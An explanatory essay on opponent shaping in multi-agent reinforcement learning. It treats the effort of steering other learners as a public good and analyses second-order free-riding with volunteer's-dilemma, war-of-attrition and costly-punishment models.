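# Who pays for shaping a group: shaping effort as a public good and second-order free-riding among learning-aware agents

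## What shaping is and why its benefits can spread to the whole group

Shaping means acting so as to steer what other agents learn. The term comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error to raise its own reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied five such agents in a simulated game called Cleanup. The agents pick apples in a field near a polluted river, and each apple is worth 1 point to whoever picks it. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of the apples, and past a certain level nothing grows. Every episode starts just past that level. Any agent can clear waste, but cleaning earns no points and takes the agent away from the field. Each agent therefore does best by staying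 in the field while others clean, but if all five stay there, no apples grow. The standard learning agents that Hughes and colleagues used as a baseline failed to find a good outcome for the group.

Now suppose that one of the five can anticipate how the other four adjust. It cleans while they clean and stops when they stop, until cleaning has become the more rewarding habit for them. The apples then grow for everybody, including an agent that did none of the steering, but the steering agent has given up time it could have spent picking. If a second agent could have done the same job, it had a good reason to leave the steering to the first.

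Something close to this tactic works in simulation. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) describes imitator agents that match the amount of cleaning they see around them. A self-interested learner playing alongside them cleaned and earned far more than selfish agents do when they play only with each other. But the designers built those imitators to reciprocate. The harder case is an agent that adopts such a policy only because it increases its own reward.

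### Naive learners, learning-aware agents and shapers

A naive learner tries to improve its own reward while treating the others' behaviour as fixed. After each stretch of play, it changes its behaviour slightly in the direction that would have earned more against what the others just did. This is a weakness because the others are changing their behaviour too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in any given round, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Two naive learners usually end up defecting permanently.

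A learning-aware agent takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the others learn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) distinguish naive agents, which act only on what they see in the current episode, from learning-aware agents, which see many episodes and can watch the others change. A shaper is a learning-aware agent that steers the others' learning for its own benefit. The literature mostly calls this "opponent shaping", although the "opponent" may be a potential partner.

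A shaper treats another agent's learning as something it can alter. This takes more than forecasting, because an agent could predict its neighbour's next adjustment and prepare the best reply without trying to change that adjustment.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, put this into one formula, and their method, LOLA, takes its name from the title. Write θ_j for the parameters of agent j, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In a simple game these may be just its probabilities of cooperating. Write V_j(θ_i, θ_j) for the total reward that j can expect when agents i and j behave as θ_i and θ_j prescribe, with later rewards counting for less. A naive j then takes the step

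Δθ_j = η ∇_j V_j(θ_i, θ_j)

where ∇_j V_j is the slope of j's reward with respect to its own parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A naive i would maximise V_i(θ_i, θ_j), its reward against j as j is now. A shaper maximises

V_i(θ_i, θ_j + Δθ_j)

which is its reward against j as j will be after learning. The shaper's own parameters come in twice, once openly and once inside Δθ_j, because what j learns depends on what i did. For a small step the expression is roughly

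V_i(θ_i, θ_j) + Δθ_j · ∇_j V_i(θ_i, θ_j)

and the second term is the value of steering: how far j moves, multiplied by how much i gains from a move in that direction. On the river, i gains when j cleans more. If i cleans no matter what, j's step points back towards the apple field. If i makes its own cleaning depend on j's, the step can turn round, and i may come out ahead even though the first term has dropped. That drop is shaping effort in its plainest form.

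Foerster and colleagues write out the two-agent case and note that the derivation holds for any number of agents. If there is a third agent k, it also eats the extra apples, but i's objective does not include k's reward, V_k. A selfish shaper therefore has no reason to count the benefit to bystanders, and it may shape less than would be best for the group, or not at all.

### Three channels of influence

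LOLA applies the formula directly by differentiating through the other agent's update, which means computing how a small change in θ_i would alter Δθ_j. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, whereas two naive learners fell into mutual defection. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) points out that LOLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, needs derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

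Their own method, M-FOS, shapes others in a second way, by learning over many episodes how they adapt. It treats a whole episode of the game as a single move in a larger game. After each episode, the others update in their usual way and the shaper chooses its policy for the next one. Its score is the sum of its rewards over the entire sequence. The shaper learns by trial and error how its behavior changes its co-players, without using derivatives of anyone's learning rule. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHAPER, which does the same with one recurrent network whose memory carries over from episode to episode. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five.

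The third channel is rewarding other agents directly. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), an agent learns a function that gives others rewards depending on what they do. It adjusts the function based on how the recipients' learning affected its own return from the game, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave. This lets it steer others without changing how it plays, which a LOLA agent can't do because it influences others only through its play.

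These distinctions are less clear in newer methods. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a technique called Advantage Alignment, which works with more than two agents. The technique gives extra weight to actions that benefit another agent when play so far has gone better than expected for the shaper, which looks much like reciprocity. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used no special shaping machinery. They trained sequence models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, half the time against another learner and half the time against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without telling the models which they faced. The models learned to cooperate, but they defected against each other when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or revealed the opponent's identity. Weis and colleagues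 attribute the cooperation to mutual pressure: each model adapts within an episode, which lets the other steer it. Their evidence comes from two players and small networks, but if the result carries over to larger groups, ordinary training on varied partners may produce some shaping ability.

### The public goods game and two kinds of free-riding

Economists study the river problem in a simplified form, the linear public goods game. In one example, five players each start with 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute. Every unit contributed returns 0.4 to each of the five players, including the contributor.

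| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Withholding is better by 0.6 in every row, because the player saves 1 and forgoes only 0.4. Yet each player ends with 2 if all five contribute, compared with 1 if all five withhold. The group gains because a contributed unit is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the five players together. The multi-player prisoner's dilemma that Souly and colleagues use has the same structure with larger payoffs. Defecting adds 1 point to a player's score, and each other player who cooperates adds 2.

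Cleanup is more complicated, because the first bit of cleaning may achieve nothing if the waste stays above the threshold, and because the apples themselves are not shared. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) points out that the public good is the apples' growth rate, and that an agent has to walk over and pick apples to benefit. An agent that stays at the river cleaning can therefore contribute a lot to apple growth but eat few apples.

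First-order free-riding is enjoying a public good without contributing to it. In the table, a first-order free-rider keeps its unit and collects 0.4 for every unit that others put in. Second-order free-riding is leaving the effort of getting people to contribute to others. A second-order free-rider may still contribute fully to the public good itself.

Suppose that one player can get all five to contribute by contributing itself and spending a further 0.5 each round on steering the others. Shaping is worthwhile for this player, because it ends with 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get if nobody contributed. The other four end with 2, so any of them who could have done the steering is better off having left it to someone else. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If steering took 1.5 instead, the shaper would end with only 0.5, and no selfish player would do it alone, even though the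 group's total would still be 3.5 higher than if nobody contributed.

### What a shaper gives up

The shaper's most direct loss is the reward it gives up while conditioning the others. An agent that refuses to clean until others clean gets fewer apples in the meantime. Even a shaper that exploits its partner has to cooperate sometimes. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins of two colours, one for each agent. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Khan and colleagues found that after SHAPER had defected on a cooperating partner, it still cooperated about a quarter of the time. They suggest that a partner that never got any cooperation back would probably learn to defect outright.

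A shaper bears the cost of the incentives it hands out. In the table, a contributor loses 0.6 on each unit, so a payment has to exceed 0.6 to make contributing worthwhile, but the payer gets back only 0.4. A lone payer who must keep compensating others therefore loses at least 0.2 per unit, even though each unit makes the group as a whole better off by 1. Two payers splitting the payment would each need to put in only a little over 0.3. An agent that is still learning to pay also bears the cost immediately but benefits only after the recipient has learned. Yang and colleagues warn that this cost can drive payments to zero before their effect becomes measurable.

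Shaping also requires exploration and training. Yang and colleagues forced all their agents to keep trying random actions, which lose points, because the effect of incentives would not have shown up otherwise. Training across episodes is also slow. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a naive learner updates after every episode of 100 choices, while SHAPER updates once per trial of 1,000 episodes. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* raises the concern that needing many episodes is a serious obstacle where a bad episode can kill someone, as in driving. The developer provides the computing time, which does not affect the agent's reward, so some of the waiting for others to act could happen before any game begins, when a developer decides whether to train a shaper.

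### Gains for everyone and gains for the shaper

The benefit to the shaper varies a lot from game to game. Khan and colleagues paired shapers with naive learners and compared the results to those of two naive learners trained together. The figures below are average rewards per episode over 100 runs, with the shaper's reward listed first. In the second game, a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they interact.

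| Pair | Coin Game | Grid-world prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER and a naive learner | 4.63 and −3.35 | 22.44 and 21.49 |
| M-FOS (evolutionary training) and a naive learner | 3.13 and 2.27 | 15.49 and 23.88 |
| Two naive learners | 0.47 and 0.26 | 5.56 and 5.56 |

In the grid-world dilemma, SHAPER roughly quadrupled both agents' rewards. In the Coin Game, the agent using SHAPER took nearly all the reward, and its partner earned much less than it would have under naive learning. The M-FOS result in the right-hand column is unusual because the shaping agent earned much less than the agent it shaped.

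Group welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, can rise even when some agents end up worse off. In the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues report −0.1 per step for SHAPER and −2.8 for its partner, against −2.0 each for two naive learners. The sum improves from −4.0 to −2.9, but the partner does worse than a naive learner paired with another naive learner. Steering another agent into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the gains is usually called extortion, and selfish shapers drift towards it when the game allows. The designer can change that by giving the shaper a different objective. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's article, M-FOS steered its partners into full cooperation once its objective was the average reward of all players.

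All of these pairings have two players, but second-order free-riding on a shaper needs at least a third agent, one that could have done the shaping itself but benefits without doing it. Meulemans and colleagues say that adding one learning-aware agent to a group of naive learners often leaves everyone better off, but the work they cite for this is mostly on two-player games.

An agent's incentive to shape a group therefore depends largely on how the gains are divided. If the shaper's private share is larger than its shaping effort, it has no reason to wait, and a second agent with the same ability would rather shape first. If most of the gain is clean water that everyone enjoys, the private share may be smaller than the effort, and each agent able to shape does better when another one does it.

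## Payoff models: when one shaper pays and the others wait

A small model based on standard public-goods theory makes the comparison between an agent's private share and its shaping effort exact. The model is illustrative and does not describe any particular learning algorithm. A group has n identical agents, each of which cares only about its own reward. If one agent shapes the group, it puts in effort c, and every agent, including the shaper, gains b. A second shaper would put in another c and add nothing.

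### When shaping pays the group and when it pays the shaper

The group gains nb in total, so shaping raises group welfare when b exceeds c/n. A selfish agent compares c only with its own gain, b. With five agents and a shaping effort of 3, shaping benefits the group when b exceeds 0.6 but benefits a lone shaper only when b exceeds 3.

| Gain to each agent (b) | Net gain to the group | Net gain to the shaper | Gain to each other agent |
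|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | −1 | 2 |
| 12 | 57 | 9 | 12 |

When b is 0.5, shaping costs the group more than it brings. When b is 2, shaping would give the five agents a joint gain of 7, but none of them will do it because an agent that shapes alone loses 1. An agent would refuse even if it knew that nobody else would ever shape, so the agents are not waiting for each other, and shaping happens only if several of them split the cost.

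When b is 12, the agents are in a volunteer's dilemma. Each would rather shape and get 9 than get nothing, but it would get 12 if another agent shaped instead.

Shaping helps the group but leaves a lone shaper worse off when the gain per agent is between c/n and c, so this range widens as the group grows. With fifty agents and the same effort of 3, it starts at 0.06. This fits the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conclusion, quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good and are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount. The model holds c fixed, but steering fifty learners probably takes more effort than steering five. If each learner adds 0.6 to the effort, shaping fifty takes 30, and a gain of 12 per agent is no longer enough for anyone to benefit from acting alone.

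### When the agents decide at the same moment

If b is larger than c, one willing agent is enough at any group size, so if no one shapes, it must be because the agents are leaving it to each other. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this situation as a game in which players choose without seeing each other's choices. If m agents are able to shape, the game has m equilibria in which exactly one of them does. In each, the shaper would do worse by withholding, and any other agent would do worse by shaping too. But identical agents that can't communicate have no way to settle which of them should shape.

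There is one more equilibrium, in which all m agents behave alike and each withholds with some probability q. An agent that shapes gets b − c for certain. An agent that withholds gets b unless the other m − 1 agents all withhold too, which happens with probability q^(m−1). An agent is willing to randomise only if the two choices are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(m−1))

Solving for q gives

q = (c/b)^(1/(m−1))

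and the probability that nobody shapes is q^m, or

(c/b)^(m/(m−1)).

The table works this out for five agents with b = 12 and c = 3, so that c/b is 0.25.

| Agents able to shape (m) | Probability that each withholds | Probability that nobody shapes | Expected net gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 51.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 48 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.177 | 45 |

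Giving more agents the ability to shape makes the group worse off, partly because sometimes nobody acts and partly because sometimes two or more agents shape when one would be enough. The potential shapers don't gain from the chance to free-ride either. Each expects b − c = 9, the same as if it shaped every time, and Diekmann notes how poor this payoff is. As the number of potential shapers grows, the probability that nobody shapes keeps rising but never exceeds c/b, here 25%.

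*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) considers a version in which anyone may volunteer but only one volunteer has to perform the task. This removes the duplicated effort, but failure still becomes more likely as the group grows. In the running example, failure would happen about 2% of the time with two potential shapers and 6.4% with five.

According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments tend to confirm the prediction that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but they typically don't find that larger groups fail more often. For *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993), Diekmann asked 328 students at the University of Mannheim to make one choice each and analysed the 301 who had understood the payoffs. When the good was worth 100 points to everyone and volunteering cost 50, 39% of students withheld in pairs and 72% in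 groups of five, while the formula predicts 50% and 84%. Diekmann didn't match the students with each other, but if their choices were independent, the good would be missing about 15% of the time in pairs and 19% in groups of five, against a predicted 25% and 42%.

The formula is also a less reliable guide to agents with a long history together than to agents that meet once or have only begun to learn. Suppose two learning agents start at the equilibrium where each withholds shaping a quarter of the time, then adjust in small steps towards higher payoffs. If one happens to shape slightly more often, the other does better by shaping less, which makes shaping more rewarding for the first. The gap widens until one agent always shapes and the other never does. At that point there is less risk that neither agent shapes, and the open question is which one ended up doing the work.

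### When the agents can wait and watch

*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) separates games in which players can observe each other from games in which they can't. If they can, each player must decide how long to wait before volunteering, and the delay harms everyone. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) treats the supply of a public good as this kind of contest, which economists call a war of attrition.

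Let r be the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward loses for each episode of delay. Let b now stand for the total discounted reward an agent gains from the moment the group is shaped. If the agent gains an extra 0.12 every episode and r = 0.01, then b = 12.

Consider an agent that is thinking about waiting a little longer. If another agent steps in meanwhile, it saves c. If nobody does, it has put off a net gain of b − c, which costs it r(b − c) per episode. The two sides balance when the other agents, taken together, step in at a rate of r(b − c)/c per episode. There are m − 1 of them, so each steps in at that rate divided by m − 1. Adding up all m agents gives the rate at which the first shaper appears:

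(m/(m−1)) · r(b − c)/c

*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) derives a more general condition for players who differ, which reduces to this one when they are all alike. With b = 12, c = 3 and r = 0.01, the rate for two potential shapers is 0.06 per episode, so the group waits about 17 episodes on average. With five potential shapers, the rate falls to 0.0375 and the average wait rises to about 27 episodes.

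Somebody always steps in eventually, but the delay destroys about 14% of the benefit with two potential shapers and 21% with five. As the number of potential shapers grows, the loss approaches c/b, or 25%. Li traces this limit to Bliss and Nalebuff and extends it to large groups whose members value the good differently. There the loss approaches c divided by the highest value that any member might place on the good.

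Whether shapers are in a waiting game depends on whether they can see each other shaping. In Cleanup, an agent can see another one cleaning the river, but within a single episode, cleaning to steer others looks the same as cleaning out of habit. The two differ in how the agent responds to others over many episodes. A potential shaper that can't tell whether another agent is already steering the group is closer to the players in Diekmann's game, and it may duplicate the effort or leave the work undone.

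A deadline changes the incentives again. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, studies two players who each lose 1 per unit of time they wait. If nobody has volunteered by the deadline, a random draw picks the volunteer. When neither player knows its own cost of volunteering, both wait for the draw if the deadline comes before each has lost half the expected cost. With b = 12 and an expected cost of 3, an immediate draw is worth 10.5 to each player. With a distant deadline, they fight a war of attrition and each expects 9.

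Morath's main result is that a player can gain by openly not finding out its own cost, because a player that learns its cost is low may prefer to give in at once, which benefits its rival. An agent usually discovers how hard a group is to shape by trying, so a similar incentive could discourage it from trying, but only if the other agents would notice that it had not tried.

### Crowding-out when effort comes in degrees

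Shaping can vary in degree. An agent can condition its behaviour on others' strictly or loosely, and it can offer large or small incentives. Suppose that E is the group's total shaping effort, each unit costs its supplier 1, and every agent gains 2√E.

One more unit of effort is then worth about 1/√E to each agent. A selfish agent adds effort while this is more than 1, so it stops when E reaches 1. For five agents together, one more unit is worth 5/√E, so their total reward net of effort is highest at E = 25, where it is 25, compared with 9 at E = 1.

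The total stays at 1 however the agents divide it up. If one agent supplies 0.4, the others want to add 0.6. This is called crowding-out, because each unit one agent supplies replaces a unit another would have supplied. If a designer built an agent that always contributed 0.8, the rest would cut back to 0.2, leaving the group with as much shaping as before. The designer's agent increases the total only if it contributes more than 1, and the selfish agents supply nothing once it contributes 1 or more.

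Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, worked out the general theory. In their model, people divide their wealth between their own consumption and a public good. Under weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium. A small transfer of wealth among contributors leaves the supply of the good unchanged, because those who gain give more and those who lose give less. A larger transfer can change who contributes, and then the supply changes too.

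Barbieri and Malueg show that when people don't know how much others value the good, crowding-out isn't always one-for-one and can be weaker or stronger. Agents in a simulation usually don't see each other's reward functions, so it is safer to expect that adding one generous shaper will make the others shape less, though the theory alone doesn't determine how much less.

### Who pays when the agents differ

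If one agent has twice the stake, it gains 4√E while the other four still gain 2√E. It wants E to reach 4. The others would stop at 1, so they contribute nothing and the agent with the larger stake supplies all 4 units. The same happens if its stake is ordinary but each unit of effort lowers its payoff by half as much. In both cases, the group gets more shaping than it would from equal agents.

When shaping is all or nothing and two potential shapers both randomise in equilibrium, the one with the lower cost is, oddly, less likely to shape. Suppose both value a shaped group at 12, and one has a cost of 3 and the other a cost of 6. Each agent's probability of withholding has to keep the other indifferent, so the lower-cost agent withholds with probability 6/12 = 0.5 and the higher-cost agent with probability 3/12 = 0.25. Diekmann illustrates this with three bystanders watching someone drown,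 where the only swimmer is the least likely to jump in.

He doubted that people would behave this way. Two other theories point to the person with the lowest cost. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't talk to each other settle on whichever solution stands out, and John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of choosing between equilibria gives the same answer here. Diekmann put the predictions against each other by varying the costs his students faced. The good was always worth 100 points. These are the results for pairs:

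| Own cost | Other player's cost | Predicted to withhold if both randomise | Actually withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | 40 | 40% | 55% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 16% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 93% |

The students with the lower cost volunteered and the others let them. The pattern was much less clear in groups of five. A student with a cost of 40 among four with a cost of 50 withheld 70% of the time, almost as often as students in groups with equal costs (72%). Students with a cost of 50 who knew that one other person had a cost of 40 withheld only 44% of the time, although they had the most reason to leave volunteering to someone else. Diekmann tested only this small difference in the larger groups, so a bigger one might still have led the group to rely on one person.

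A time limit can also determine who volunteers. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) models a group that needs one member to do a job everyone would rather avoid. If the game can go on forever, each member has an equilibrium in which they volunteer at once. If the game has a known end, only one of these equilibria remains.

To see why, suppose the game lasts 1,000 episodes and shaping gives each agent an extra 0.12 per episode, again discounted at 0.01. Near the end, too few episodes are left to make up for the effort. Shaping stops being worthwhile about 69 episodes before the end for an agent with a cost of 6, and about 29 episodes before the end for an agent with a cost of 3. Once the higher-cost agent has dropped out, the other knows that nobody else will shape, so it does best to shape immediately. The higher-cost agent can foresee this, so it isn't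 willing to shape just before that point either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the first episode. The lower-cost agent therefore shapes at the start, and the other never does.

Bilodeau and Slivinski conclude that, other things equal, the job goes to whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost or stands to benefit for longest. In a university department, for example, people near retirement are less likely to end up as chair. The more impatient agent also goes first, provided that impatience doesn't change the ratio of benefit to cost. In the example with 0.12 per episode, impatience lowers the ratio because an impatient agent values the whole stream of future rewards less, and this makes the agent more willing to wait.

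This logic requires the agents to know each other's costs and to reason backwards through hundreds of episodes. Li drops the assumption that players know how much the others value the good. Then at most one player may contribute at the start, and some wait until others have had time to act. If two players' possible valuations span the same range but the others think one of them is more likely to value the good highly, the others wait for that player, who then has less reason to wait and contributes sooner. A shaper known to have a large stake in cooperation could therefore end up doing work that an agent with an equal but less well-known stake avoids.

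The model closest to learning agents is in Myatt and Wallace's *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, where players revise their choices over time, usually but not always towards the one with the highest payoff. In the long run, the volunteer need not be the player with the lowest cost. A player with a relatively high cost may volunteer instead if its behaviour is stable. So if a group of learning agents settles on one shaper, it may not be the agent that can shape at the lowest cost.

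### Private gains and too much shaping

In all of these cases the shaper gains only what everyone else gains, but shapers often get something extra. Bilodeau and Slivinski mention the perks of chairing a department, such as prestige, a larger office and less teaching, but set aside the case where they make the job attractive in itself. A shaper's extra gain can come from extortion.

If the shaper also receives a gain x that no other agent gets, its net payoff becomes b + x − c, which has the same effect as reducing c by x. In the earlier case where b = 2 and c = 3, an agent would shape alone only if x were above 1. When b = 12 and c = 3, raising x from 0 to 2 lowers c − x from 3 to 1, and the probability that all five potential shapers withhold falls from 0.177 to about 0.045. Each agent still prefers that another agent do the shaping, but it is more willing to do it itself.

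Once x is larger than c, an agent gains from shaping whatever the others do. This solves the problem if only one agent can shape, but if all five can, all five do, although one would be enough. Suppose that x is 4 and that each shaper takes it from the other agents. The takings cancel out, and subtracting 3 for the effort of shaping leaves each agent with 12 − 3 = 9. The group's net gain is 45, the same as its expected gain when each of the five agents might leave the shaping to another.

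The results of Khan and colleagues from the previous section roughly indicate how large x can be. In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER's gain over naive learning was only about 1 point larger than its partner's, so its private advantage barely covered its effort. With M-FOS, the partner gained more than the shaper, so a second agent able to shape would have had a reason to wait. In the Coin Game, SHAPER's partner lost out, so an agent in the partner's role had no benefit to free-ride on. These comparisons use the partner as a stand-in for the rest of the group, but a bystander that nobody was shaping might have done better or worse.

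A private gain can also shrink as more agents pursue it. Suppose shapers divide a fixed pool of 10 equally and each still spends 3. A third shaper gains by joining, because its share is 3.3, but a fourth would not, because its share would be 2.5. The three shapers therefore spend 9 in total to share 10, and two of them add nothing to the group's cooperation.

*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) is about games in which several people have to volunteer before anyone benefits. Volunteers bear their cost even if too few others join, so nobody wants to be the only one, and a group in which everyone holds back can stay that way. The paper's thesis is that a reward split among the volunteers overcomes this trap. Each volunteer's share is largest when volunteers are scarce, which is also when the group most needs another one.

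### Shapers that want different things

Two agents may both want a group shaped but disagree about how. For example, a department chair can favour teaching or research. Similarly, a shaper on the river might want the others to clean while it picks apples, but a rival shaper might want it to clean with the others.

Suppose a group steered in an agent's preferred direction is worth 12 to it, and a group steered in a rival's direction is worth 12 − d. Shaping still lowers the shaper's payoff by 3. If d is 2, the agent gets 9 by acting and 10 by leaving the job to the rival, so it waits. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that as long as everyone would still rather let anyone else do the job, disagreement about how to do it has no effect on who volunteers. If d is 5, the agent gets only 7 by leaving the job to the rival, so it does better to act first. Bilodeau and Slivinski mention that someone might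 run for chair just to keep another person out, but they don't analyse this case because the game is then no longer a war of attrition. In this example, the agents stop waiting and try to act first when d exceeds 3, the payoff lost by shaping.

If the group keeps learning, the first shaper may not settle its direction, because a rival can steer it back. Shaping then becomes a contest. In the simplest standard model, each agent's chance of getting its way equals its share of the total effort. Two shapers that each stand to lose d if the other wins will each exert effort d/4. With d = 8, each exerts 2 and wins half the time, the same odds as if both had exerted any smaller equal effort. With m shapers that all want different outcomes, total effort is d(m − 1)/m, which is 4 for two shapers and 6.4 for five. Adding potential shapers therefore increases total effort when they disagree about the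 direction, whereas it lengthens the wait when they agree.

Shapers who disagree about priorities can harm a group without directly opposing each other. One may care mostly about clean water and another about leaving enough apples on the trees for more to grow. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, show that voluntary contributions to several public goods typically produce the wrong mix of goods and too little overall. A group with these two shapers could end up with a clean river and a bare orchard, even though neither wanted that.

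Free-riding also returns in a contest when shapers have allies. If two agents want the same outcome and a third opposes them, each ally benefits fully from whatever the other spends. When all three have 8 at stake, each side spends 2 in total, as in a one-against-one contest, and the two allies again have to decide which of them will contribute their side's 2.

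## Models of costly punishment and how far they carry over to shaping

Biologists and economists have studied a problem much like the shaper's for more than forty years. They ask why anyone would give up part of their own payoff to punish people who don't contribute to a public good, when everyone else benefits from the punishment without giving up anything. Most of their models are evolutionary, meaning that strategies with higher payoffs become more common over time, because their users have more offspring or because others copy them.

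### The punisher's disadvantage

Take the five-player public goods game from earlier, in which each player keeps or contributes 1 unit and every contributed unit returns 0.4 to each player. Now add a second stage in which a player can pay γ to take β away from a defector, meaning someone who kept their unit. Suppose the group has X contributors who never punish, Z contributors who punish every defector, and Y defectors. One round then pays

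contributor: 0.4(X + Z)

punisher: 0.4(X + Z) − γY

defector: 1 + 0.4(X + Z) − βZ

A defector would lose 0.6 by switching to contributing, so punishment makes switching worthwhile once the fines, βZ, exceed 0.6. But a punisher earns γY less than a contributor who doesn't punish. With three contributors, one punisher, one defector, γ = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the contributors get 1.6 each and the punisher gets 1.3. As long as any defectors remain, the non-punishing contributors increase faster than the punishers. Eventually the fines become too small to deter anyone, and the defectors take over.

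This argument compares the punisher's earnings with other players' earnings, not with what the punisher would have earned without punishing. If the fine persuades the defector to contribute from the next round on, the punisher spends 0.3 once and gets an extra 0.4 in every later round. The bystanders get the same 0.4 without spending anything, but the punisher still gains overall. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) draw the same distinction in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, remarking that evolution is about relative payoffs and Nash equilibrium about absolute ones. A learning agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward has no reason to give up something profitable because its neighbours profit more. The evolutionary argument applies fully to such an agent only if someone compares the agents, keeps the high scorers and discards the rest.

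In 1980 the sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out that if people use rewards or punishments to get others to contribute, somebody has to take on the burden of providing them, which is also a collective action problem. In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi treated the sanctioning system itself as a public good, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a solution to the problem.

### Punishing those who don't punish

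Axelrod simulated 20 agents. In each round, every agent has one opportunity to defect, which gains it 3 and makes each of the others lose 1. The probability that any given agent will see the defection is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each opportunity, and the potential defector knows it. An agent that sees a defection can give up 2 to make the defector lose 9. Each agent inherits two traits: boldness, which sets the highest risk of being seen that it will accept, and vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none.

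Vengeful agents lose payoff when they punish, so vengefulness tends to dwindle and the norm against defecting collapses. Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents can also punish those they see letting a defection pass. The punisher and the punished lose the same amounts as they do when a defection is punished, and an agent's vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment. With the metanorm, the norm against defecting held in all five runs of 100 generations.

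Galan and Izquierdo repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When boldness is very low, the only defections left are those least likely to be seen. An agent that sees one and does not punish it is unlikely to be seen either, so it avoids the loss in payoff from punishing at little risk. Vengefulness declines, which makes not punishing even safer, and eventually boldness becomes advantageous again.

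The result also depended on extreme stakes. In one round an agent can gain at most 3 by defecting, but the others can fine it up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm's fine and the cost of enforcing it by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because agents kept defecting often enough for others to notice who failed to punish it.

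Galan and Izquierdo suspect that metanorms also need a strong link between the two kinds of vengefulness, because otherwise an agent could follow the norm but avoid enforcing it. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, broadly supports Axelrod's results and finds no need for the link. This simulated result should count for more than their conjecture, but it doesn't remove the problem of rare and hidden defections.

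James Fowler's 2005 model, in which players could stay out of the game, also had punishers fine contributors who didn't punish. Work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1992 revealed a more general weakness of this solution, as *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) recounts. Once people punish non-punishers, they can sustain almost any behaviour, including behaviour that does the group no good.

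### Making the disadvantage smaller, or avoiding it

Contributing costs 0.6 a round however many others contribute, but the punisher's extra cost, γY, falls to zero as defectors disappear. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) relies on this asymmetry. When defectors are rare, even weak competition between groups can offset the punishers' small disadvantage, because groups with many punishers hold together and replace groups that fall apart. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, objects that this can't explain how punishment gets started where nearly everyone defects. For artificial agents, the counterpart of group selection would be a designer who compares whole groups and copies the best ones.

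Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd proposed in 2004 that people enforce contributions by refusing help. In their model, players finish a public goods game and then help one another when in need, but those who didn't contribute lose their claim to be helped. Refusing leaves a player better off than helping would, so no one gains by leaving enforcement to others. This works only if people know each other's records and future help is worth more than what they give up by contributing. They also have to agree that shirking justifies a refusal, or the person who refuses will look like the shirker. Learning agents playing only Cleanup have no separate favours to withhold.

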